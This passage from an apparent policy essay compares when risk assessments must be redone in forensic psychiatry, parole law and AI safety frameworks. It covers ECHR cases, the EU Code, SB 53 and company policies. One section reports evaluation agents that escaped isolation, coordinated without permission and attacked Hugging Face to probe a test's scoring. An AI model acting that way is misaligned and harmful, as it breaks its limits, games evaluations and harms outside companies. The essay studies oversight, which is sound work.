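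Souter replied in dissent that the policy guaranteed nothing, since the board had complete discretion over whether new information mattered. All the early reviews Georgia gave as examples took place after the appeals court had ruled against the state. He also cited the board's statement that the severity of the offence was the overriding factor in its decisions on life prisoners. If so, a prisoner would rarely gain much by showing that he had changed.

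A rough calculation supports the dissenters. If an important change or discovery can come at any time, the average wait for the next scheduled review is eighteen months when reviews are every three years and four years when they are every eight. If a successful request brings a review within six months, about seven in ten of these developments would have to lead to early review to bring the average wait under the eight-year interval down to eighteen months. Souter noted that Georgia had given no evidence that its early reviews made up for the longer interval. However, the state's figures showed that about a fifth of prisoners in the 1999 fiscal year received review dates within three years, so the board did not apply the maximum to everyone.

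Early review is a particularly poor substitute for scheduled review when the new information concerns the assessment itself. A prisoner knows when he has finished a course or fallen ill, but he may never hear that researchers have discredited the test used to rate him. A scheduled review at least gives someone an occasion to check the test.

### Outdated expert reports in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew enough about a person's present condition to keep detaining him. In *H.W. v. Germany* (2013), the applicant had been in preventive detention since December 2007, after serving a sentence for rape and sexual offences against children. When a Berlin court extended the detention in January 2010, the only psychiatric report on his dangerousness was more than twelve and a half years old. The Berlin judges saw no need for a new report because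 he had not had the therapy he needed and did not seem to have reflected on his crimes.

The German government argued that courts had to consult an expert only if they were considering release. This was close to circular, since a new report might have given the courts a reason to consider it. It was also unclear whether the man had changed. He had aged by more than twelve years, and since 2006 he had spoken confidentially with the prison's psychological service every month. The prison authority itself thought a new report would be useful.

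The Strasbourg court found a violation of the right to liberty. It held that a gap this long generally requires recent expert advice when someone's dangerousness comes from a disorder that people without medical training cannot easily judge. An outside expert was especially important because the man distrusted the prison staff and the two sides had reached a deadlock. The Strasbourg court said the German courts should at least have tried to obtain such advice. They appointed an expert at the next review, before the Strasbourg judgment, but the man refused the examination and the German court extended his detention again.

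The court has not set a maximum age for expert reports. It found a violation in *Ruiz Rivera v. Switzerland* (2014), where the last psychiatric report was less than four years old. The authorities also had a recent annual report from the man's therapists, but the court did not accept it as equivalent to an independent psychiatric report. But in *Dörr v. Germany* (2013), the court accepted a six-year-old report because the detention centre's psychologist had confirmed the disorders described in it.

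*D.J. v. Germany* (2017) also ended without a violation of the right to liberty. In October 2009, a Berlin court had relied on expert opinions from 2005 and 2006 and refused to order a new one, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *The right of appeal for the review of the detention*. The Berlin court had also heard D.J. in person and read a prison statement that he refused all treatment.

| Case | Age of newest expert report | Other evidence | Violation? |
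|---|---|---|---|
| H.W. | Over 12.5 years | Prison statement and hearing | Yes |
| Dörr | 6 years | Confirmation by the centre's psychologist | No |
| Ruiz Rivera | Under 4 years | Therapists' annual report | Yes |
| D.J. | 3 to 4 years | Prison statement and hearing | No |

The age of the reports alone cannot explain these results, since those on D.J. and Ruiz Rivera were about equally old. The detained man's relations with staff also seem to have mattered. H.W. was willing to work with a therapist he could trust, but not with the prison's staff, so their opinion of him could not easily replace an outsider's. The court thought Ruiz Rivera's case resembled H.W.'s.

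*Kadusic v. Switzerland* (2018) is less useful on this point because it involved two faults. Switzerland had relied on outdated medical assessments to keep a prisoner in psychiatric detention beyond his original sentence, and had also failed to move him to a suitable institution.

The German courts in *H.W.* treated the man's lack of change as a reason not to reassess him, but they had no current expert evidence that he was unchanged. An AI developer can confirm that a model is unchanged by checking that its weights are identical to those it tested. Even then, the original assessment may have been wrong.

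### What reopens the assessment of a model

In parole and detention cases, new information often helps someone whose risk the authorities may have overestimated. With AI models, the main worry is that the developer underestimated the risk. Incidents can reveal behaviour that testing did not, and better elicitation can raise the estimate of a model's capabilities.

A new jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, does not change the estimate of the model's abilities but undermines conclusions about its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 harmful requests in tests, but stop only 60 when the user knows the jailbreak. Those users now get 40 of every 100 harmful requests through instead of 1, although the developer has not changed the model.

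The EU Code of Practice covers all of these discoveries, because any of them can undermine the developer's case for accepting the risk. Its examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations or materially improve the available methods. A developer may therefore have to reopen an assessment because a competitor has an accident or a university develops a new technique.

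Company frameworks are less consistent. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version provided for updating a safety case after deployment in light of red-teaming and revised threat models. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was still within the accepted range of risk. Its current policy bases the triggers for off-cycle updates on comparisons with models it has already analysed, so it does not clearly cover a discovery about an old model. OpenAI's 2025 rule on changed deployment conditions has a similar gap. Microsoft's six-monthly check for better elicitation takes place whether or not anyone reports a discovery.

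California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. But a developer could file a report on time without reconsidering its earlier assessment of the model's risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that the agents had coordinated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined in.

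OpenAI learned from the attack that its existing agents could get around their isolation, work together without permission and attack a real company. The attack did not make the agents more capable. The involvement of 700 agents makes a freak malfunction less likely, but they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they shared a setting and exchanged messages.

METR thought the agents carried out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. Many tests use automatic scoring, so if agents will break into outside systems to learn about a scorer, a developer has reason to recheck the results of other tests, including those the agents appeared to pass honestly.

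Over the following weeks OpenAI stopped internal work on its unreleased Astra model where that work did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI reassessed Astra's hacking ability in the same period. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it. OpenAI was preparing Astra for release and would have had to assess it anyway, so the incident may not explain the change of rating or all of the pauses.

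The incident also involved a change of setting, not only new information. Running more than a thousand agents at once is different from running one, so a developer that had assessed them only singly would have had reason to reassess before the attack. The incident was a late trigger for reassessment, since OpenAI identified its agents' role about a week after the attack ended. A victim with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the attack at all.

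### A better test of the same model

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds no dangerous ability and releases it. A year later, its testers develop a better method, apply it to the same weights and find that the model could have helped with a serious cyberattack. A rule that requires reassessment only when the model changes would leave the clearance in place, even though it was wrong from the start.

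New information can change a patient's risk rating even when the patient has not changed. If police discover that he committed an assault ten years ago under another name, his historical score on the HCR-20 may have to rise because the earlier assessor did not know about the assault.

An ability that testers missed is in one respect worse than one that appears between two reassessments, because users have had access to it since the model's release.

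Learning that a test is weak should also change the assessment before anyone retests the model. Suppose one in ten comparable models has a dangerous ability, and testers believe their test detects it in 60 percent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. They later learn that the test detects it in only 20 percent, so they build a new one that detects it in 90 percent.

| What the developer knows | Chance that the model has the ability |
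|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It passed the old test, which supposedly detects 60% | 4.3% |
| It passed the old test, which really detects only 20% | 8.2% |
| It also passed the new test, which detects 90% and everything the old one would | 1.1% |

The model has not changed, but the estimated risk almost doubles when the developer learns how weak the old test was. The same doubt applies to every model that passed that test, so the developer should reconsider all of them. Similarly, the errors consultants found in version 1.2 of PATTERN raised doubts about the scores of prisoners whose records were correct.

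Retesting every old model after each improvement in method would be very expensive. A developer could first try the new method on the one or two older models that came closest to a threshold, and stop if their scores hardly changed. It would also have to check its cutoffs. If it set them using scores from the old method, a harmless model could score above them under a better method.

A more serious objection is that developers will have less reason to look for better tests if each one they find forces them to reassess models they have already cleared. A calendar trigger can reduce this problem if each scheduled reassessment has to use the best methods known by then, including those that outsiders have published. The developer would then have to deal with the new results at the next reassessment even if its own testers had stopped looking for better methods.

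The urgency of the reassessment depends on who knows the new method. While only the developer's testers know it, users can do no more with the model than before, and the company has time to strengthen its safeguards. Once somebody publishes the method, anyone with access to the model can try it, so the danger increases that day even though the weights are the same ones the developer cleared.

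## What each regime treats as a material change

Most reassessment rules depend on a word such as "important", "significant", "material" or "substantial", but few define it. Hospitals and developers need a way to tell which changes require reassessment.

### A test based on the decision

People assess risk to make decisions, such as whether to release a patient or launch a model. A change is material if it could alter that decision.

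The size of a change alone doesn't determine whether it passes this test. If a model doubles its score on a chemistry evaluation but is still far below the level at which its developer would add safeguards, the developer will carry on as before. If a patient is allowed leave only because his landlady rings the clinic when he stops taking his tablets, her going on holiday may be enough to cancel it.

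Almost any change could alter a decision, so the test also needs to say how likely that must be. Let p be the chance that a reassessment would change the decision, L the loss from leaving a wrong decision in place, and c the cost of reassessing. Reassessment is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a reassessment costs 1 unit (c) and a wrong decision costs 100 (L). A change with a 2 percent chance of altering the decision carries an expected loss of 2, twice the cost of reassessing, so it is material. The break-even chance is c/L, or 1 percent, so a change with a 0.5 percent chance would not justify a reassessment.

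The loss L, which again includes harm in both directions, depends on how long the wrong decision would last. If a loss of 100 builds up evenly over the six months before the next scheduled review, only 25 of it is still to come after four and a half months. The same 2 percent chance then gives an expected loss of 0.5, and the reassessment can wait for the scheduled date. This reasoning doesn't apply to irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

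Whether a change is material also depends on the decision being made. A patient's improvement from high to moderate risk might justify escorted leave without coming close to justifying discharge.

### Five kinds of change

An assessment can become unreliable because of a change in any of these:

- the subject, as when a patient relapses or a developer trains a model further
- the setting, as when a patient moves into a flat or a model gets a web browser
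- the supervision or safeguards, as when clinic visits stop or a developer loosens a filter
- the evidence, as when a witness retracts a statement or testers find a better method
- the standard, as when a legislature or company moves the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk

Some events belong to more than one kind. Unsupervised leave, for example, changes both the patient's setting and his supervision.

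A change in setting is easy to miss when it starts in another vendor's product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may work less well after the update because their vendor tested them with the old estimates. If the hospital asked each vendor only whether its own product had changed, the alarm vendor could truthfully answer no.

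The table compares the wording of eight rules. "Named" means the rule mentions that kind of change, or an example of it, as a reason to act before the next scheduled date. "Judgement" means a more general phrase could cover the change, and "omitted" means nothing in the wording clearly covers it.

| Rule | Subject | Setting | Supervision or safeguards | Evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
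| HCR-20 guidance | Judgement | Named | Named | Judgement | Omitted |
| California early parole hearings | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Named | Judgement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Named | Named | Judgement | Omitted | Omitted |
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named | Named | Named | Omitted |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Named | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Named | Named | Judgement | Omitted | Omitted |
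| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Named | Named | Judgement | Judgement | Omitted |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Named | Judgement | In the next report | Omitted | Omitted |

Some of these entries are debatable. Two of the entries for the HCR-20 guidance rest on a single example, unsupervised leave, and Google DeepMind's entry for setting reflects its review before external launch, not a general rule about new tools. The table omits calendar rules, such as the federal Bureau of Prisons', because they name no kind of change. In principle they cover all five kinds, since any change would be considered at the next scheduled reassessment.

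The forensic rules rely more on judgement, which is appropriate because nobody could list in advance everything that might happen in a patient's life. A developer makes most of the changes to its own models and safeguards, so it could list many more of them than the AI frameworks do.

None of the eight rules lists a change in the standard itself as a material change. Perhaps the people who write the rules expect to deal with it themselves when they revise the standard. Such a change can still alter decisions, as the new PATTERN cutpoints of 2022 could for prisoners whose scores were near them.

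### The legal definitions

The EU AI Act has the most detailed definition, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, but not to general-purpose models as such. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

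Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system changed in this way counts as a new one and should undergo a new conformity assessment. Its examples are a change of operating system or software architecture. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the definition requires an actual effect. Under the definition, a provider might have to do much of the new assessment to find out whether the change had an effect. The recital's wording is closer to the decision-based test, but recitals guide interpretation and have no binding force of their own.

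The exception for planned changes means a provider need not repeat work it has already done. It also applies to systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider set out the changes beforehand and the assessment covered them. But CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that lists fifty possible updates could make all of them without a new assessment, which is reasonable only if somebody examined the likely effects of all fifty.

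The definition doesn't say how large an effect on compliance has to be. CERRE takes the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, and asks whether any of these changes would be substantial:

- The retailer starts using the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the cutoff for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
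- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

CERRE treats all four examples as unclear. Its members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might prefer a narrow definition, but anyone can check the examples against the Act and see the difficulty. The decision-based test does not settle them either, but the retailer can use it to decide what to find out. For example, retraining matters if it might make the system reject so many more older applicants that the retailer would stop using it.

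The European Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification by June 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems apply only from late 2027 or 2028. CERRE notes that the definition is hard to apply to general-purpose systems because they have no initial conformity assessment as a baseline. The Commission's one-third guideline on modified general-purpose models covers who becomes the provider, not whether an assessment still holds.

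The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closest to the decision-based test, because its trigger is reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risk. It uses the same phrase for the developer's framework as a whole. Its examples include safeguards that have become "materially less effective" and models with "materially changed capabilities". These are useful, but they define "materially undermined" partly by repeating "materially". The chapter also doesn't specify how likely a problem must be for the grounds to count as reasonable, so two developers could treat the same 2 percent chance differently.

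The Code lowers the cost of reassessment by letting developers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Suppose a change affects only a model's filters, and redoing that part costs 0.2 units instead of 1. With a loss of 100 units, the break-even chance falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, so more changes are worth checking when a developer can check them separately.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company determines when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to disclose it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely and also does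 not specify how much a model must change.

The word "modified" also limits these laws. Further training clearly modifies a model, but loosening a filter around identical weights is hard to describe as deploying a modified version, and finding a better test is even harder to describe that way. A developer covered by both California's law and the EU Code could avoid this gap by using the Code's broader wording for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both in a single document for a hypothetical company.

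### A patient who loses his supervising team

Suppose a review board discharged a man with schizophrenia to his own flat because a community team would visit him twice a week. A year later the health service closes the team and offers him a monthly clinic appointment instead. He is well, he still takes his medication, and nothing in his history has changed.

A rule limited to changes in the patient would miss this. The HCR-20 guidance covers it if the clinician considers it an important change, as they should, because the board relied on the visits. If there is a 10 percent chance that a fresh assessment would lead to different arrangements, the expected loss from not reassessing is 10 units by the earlier figures, compared with 1 unit for reassessing.

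The closure also makes any wrong decision last longer. If each contact would reveal a relapse, the average delay in detecting one is just under two days with twice-weekly visits and about fifteen days with monthly appointments.

The people who are leaving are the ones most likely to notice a change in this man and reassess him. The health service should therefore treat closing the team as a decision gate and, before the last visit, reassess every patient whose discharge depended on the team. Those patients are easy to find if each report lists the services its rating relies on; otherwise somebody will have to reread every file.

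### One customer with fewer safeguards

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It can exempt trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory that might need detailed answers about a virus. In 2024 the company planned to vet such partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and it called this vetting a "compensating control".

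Exempting one approved laboratory from a model's filters hardly affects the developer's decision to offer the model to the public, because everyone else faces the same filters as before. But giving the laboratory unfiltered access is a new decision, and the developer needs to vet the laboratory carefully to learn who works there, how it protects its accounts and whether anyone will monitor its use. The developer doesn't need to test the model again, provided it already knows what the model can do without filters.

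The exemption would not trigger a reassessment under most of the rules in the table. It does not make the model a modified version under California's law. The filters work as well as before for almost everyone, so the change probably does not undermine the justification that the EU Code requires. Anthropic's policy lists exemptions among its safeguards, so granting one under the existing scheme would not depart from the policy. The AI Act's exception for planned changes follows the same reasoning.

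This seems right for a single customer, but the expected losses from exemptions can add up. Suppose each exemption has a 0.1 percent chance of being a mistake that a review would correct, and each mistake causes a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 0.1 units per customer, too little to justify a review costing 1 unit. With fifty customers it is 5 units, more than enough to justify a single review of the whole scheme. The volume of unfiltered use can also grow very large. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

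A general weakening of the filters would be a clearer case. Anthropic commits to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" from the practices described in a Risk Report, generally in the next report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The next report has to discuss how the changes affected overall risk, but that analysis could appear months after the filters changed. The decision-based test would require the analysis before the change, because the company chooses when to make the change and has time to assess it.

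### A threshold redrawn around the same model

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The change affected every model the company had already judged against the old wording.

| Element | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help to create or obtain and deploy a weapon | Replace scarce expertise, so that a team can do the whole job without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
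| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant. It said its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and the change a weakening of the policy. He pointed out that the policy itself described the change as a revision.

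The new threshold includes less severe harm, so calling it "strictly harder" to cross is not quite right. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold. But the critics are right about what matters most for current models. A model can help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, and might then cross only the old threshold.

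*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic raised the threshold without running new evaluations. It adds that a model's failure to reach the new threshold does not show that it failed to reach the old one. This is correct, because a model that can't replace an expert may still give substantial help. Anthropic's claim that its earlier arguments carry over is plausible for most of them, since a model that gives little help can't replace an expert. But Anthropic also says in the system card that it is uncertain how far Opus 4.8 could speed up weapons development by people who already have expertise, which is close to what the old threshold covered.

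Whether the change was material depends on what Anthropic would do differently. Under its policy, when a model crosses this threshold, the company extends the model's existing weapons protections to a wider range of uses and prepares policy recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Opus 4.8 already had strong classifiers for known weapons, so a wrong answer about CB-2 would leave only some uses less protected.

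Checking would also have required little work, because judging the existing results against both versions of a threshold doesn't require repeating any experiments. If the check takes a twentieth of the effort of a full reassessment, or 0.05 units, and the potential loss is 100 units, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the decision would change is more than one in 2,000.

A company that redraws a threshold should apply the old and new versions to every current model and publish both sets of results. The change can fairly be called a clarification in practice if every model gets the same result under both versions. Otherwise, the company has changed its decision about at least one model and should explain why. A prison service could do the same when it moves the cutpoints on a tool like PATTERN, since it already has the scores.

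Current rules require less than this. The EU Code calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, and California's law requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither explicitly requires the developer to reassess its existing models under the new wording. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports do apply the current thresholds to all its public models, but a reader comparing this year's models with last year's also needs the old thresholds.

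### Estimating the chance before reassessing

The decision-based test is hard to apply because knowing how likely a reassessment is to change the decision requires knowing roughly what it would find, and someone who already knew that wouldn't need the reassessment.

This is difficult, but less so than it looks, because the test requires only a rough estimate. In the running example, it is enough to know whether the chance is above or below 1 percent, which past records can often show. If a hospital reassessed 200 patients after they lost their housing and changed its decision about 8 of them, 4 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for the next patient.

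When records are not enough, a quick screening test can replace the full assessment. For the earlier change with a 2 percent chance of altering the decision, suppose a screen costs 0.1 units, gives a warning in 80 percent of the cases where the decision should change, and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the rest.

The screen gives a warning in about 11.4 percent of cases. After a warning, the chance that the decision should change rises from 2 to 14 percent, so a full reassessment is clearly worthwhile. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 0.45 percent, which is below the break-even point.

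| Policy | Cost of testing | Expected loss from missed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reassess | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always reassess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Screen first, then reassess after a warning | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

With these figures, screening is the best policy only if it catches at least 61 percent of the important cases. If it caught only half, the total would rise to about 1.2 units, and it would be better to reassess every time.

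AI developers already use early or lighter checks to decide when to test further. According to a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI ran automated tests on every model its framework covered before deployment, and an internal group could then recommend deeper tests such as expert red-teaming. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its critical levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks, the company tested more often and brought forward its safeguards. The EU Code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. These might depend on time, training compute, user access or new tools. The developer can then widen the assessment if the results are worrying.

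Opus 4.8 shows where screening can go wrong. As with Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks and otherwise relied on a stronger model, in this case Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most tests, such as virology questions with images (0.47 against 0.57). But it scored higher on one part of a test of designing DNA fragments that evade safety screening (0.46 against 0.09), and slightly higher on predicting how RNA sequences would perform. A few higher scores may mean little, but a developer should decide before running a screen which results will lead to full tests.

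Whoever chooses the screen also influences what it can find. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that make up a dangerous one, and that all developers use it in place of their own loosely defined thresholds. Such a list would suit screening well, since a simple skill is easier to test than the ability to build a weapon, and it would let outsiders compare companies. But a model might reach the dangerous ability through skills that aren't on the list.

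A new kind of change is harder to deal with because there are no records to consult and nobody knows how much a screen would miss. The decision then has to depend on how large the loss could be. If a wrong decision could be catastrophic, even a very small chance of error justifies a full reassessment.

Automated tests and short rating scales mostly detect changes in the person or model being assessed. They won't show that a clinic has closed, that a customer has lost control of its account or that someone has rewritten a threshold. A checklist works better for these changes. Each assessment can list the services, safeguards, evidence and standards it relies on, and a staff member can check monthly whether they are all still in place.

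## Who decides that reassessment is due, and what holds until it is done

Whether a change counts as material may depend on who judges it. A hospital that finds a patient unchanged saves its staff several hours of work, and a developer that finds its new model no more capable than the last one avoids weeks of testing and perhaps a delayed launch. Forensic rules allow for this by letting other people, including the patient, start a review, while AI rules mostly leave the decision to the developer.

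### Who can demand a review of a detained person

Under Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone in detention can ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful and to order release if it is not. In England and Wales, a hospital patient under a restriction order can apply to a tribunal once between six and twelve months after the order and once in each later year. He doesn't have to show that anything about him has changed. The hospital must then send the tribunal current reports, so the application leads to a new clinical judgement as well as a hearing.

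The tribunal can also act on what it finds. Until the early 1980s it could only advise the Home Secretary about restricted patients, and the Home Secretary could ignore the advice. In *X v. United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights held that this did not satisfy Article 5(4). Parliament then gave tribunals the power to discharge these patients.

In Canada, a review board can hold an early hearing on its own initiative or at the patient's request. It must hold one if the hospital asks, or if the hospital has significantly tightened the restrictions on a patient for more than seven days. The hospital initially decides whether the tightening is significant, but patients have challenged these decisions in court.

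The right to request reassessment is limited. A German court can set a period in which it will not accept further requests, and a California prisoner may petition only once every three years. Some patients are too ill or too discouraged to apply, so in England the authorities must refer a case if no tribunal has considered it for a set period.

### "We determine"

Anthropic's rule on analyses between Risk Reports covers "a model that we determine is (1) significantly more capable" than earlier ones. The 30-day deadline for internal models also starts when the company makes its own determination, and the threshold for automated AI research counts as met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds.

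Under this wording, no duty arises unless Anthropic itself concludes that a model is significantly more capable, even if most outside experts would conclude that it is. The EU Code's trigger is "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has undermined the earlier assessment, so a regulator can argue that a developer should have acted on the evidence it had, whatever it concluded.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the company's risk assessments. The officer, whom NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies as Sam McCandlish, also decides how to interpret the policy. Both men co-founded the company. The board normally hears of their decisions afterwards. It has to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models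 already create much of the risk.

Employees are a partial check. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Reports, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach. But if the company failed to make a determination, that would be hard to report as a breach, because these duties begin only after it makes one.

thezvi concludes that the policy rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. thezvi also expects any leading developer to rewrite or sidestep a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to take precautions with a plainly dangerous model even if it has crossed none. If so, the developer's general view of the danger decides what happens, and the written threshold adds little.

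### Outside checks on a developer

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares, the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

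The policy does not let the trust order new tests of a model, though the directors it elects could put pressure on an executive who refused to run them. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even without that limit, electing directors is a slow way to decide whether a model needs testing this month.

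Outside experts have more say in individual assessments. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. It requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, but only the trust can find that the redactions are heavy enough.

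METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but made no redactions.

The review of automated research was more thorough and accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. Anthropic had publicly written in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold applies. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just under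 two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 on one indicator from the private figures. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the decision was.

Readers still cannot check much of METR's own work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted this limitation, arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason to withhold evidence, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would show whether the company had judged its threshold correctly.

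METR takes no payment for its work but relies on developers for access to their models. It can publish a disagreement but cannot require a new assessment, so it resembles the English tribunals before they could order discharge. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to redo the assessment.

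Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who Amodei says have employee-like access. They could notice a change in a model within days, while a reviewer of Risk Reports may learn of it months later.

Of the outside bodies, the European Commission has the strongest powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. These alerts and complaints are the closest AI equivalents to a patient's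 application, but neither obliges the Commission to evaluate the model.

Illinois will add an audit requirement from 2028. The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors may question. An auditor who checks only procedure could confirm that Anthropic published an analysis after each determination, but could not judge whether Anthropic should have made a determination sooner. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's own policy checks only procedure.

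### What Anthropic determined in November 2026

Several news outlets reported in November that Anthropic had put part of its safety policy into effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the company had "activated" part of the policy. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian summary of a Gizmodo report, says a threshold was crossed that calls for extra safety measures.

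The underlying event was a change of wording in Anthropic's filings for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions and quotes the one of 10 November, in which the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

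| Date in 2026 | Statement on the threshold |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report puts the speedup below a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic's filing says the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
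| 10 November | Anthropic's filing says the company has met it |

Anthropic therefore made the decision itself. The passage Zinner quotes names no individual, but under the policy the decision would most naturally fall to Amodei and McCandlish.

Outside pressure may have helped. METR's review came out five days earlier, and companies selling shares face legal liability for misleading investors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But before METR published, Anthropic had already said it might soon meet the threshold, so the timing does not prove that the review changed Anthropic's position.

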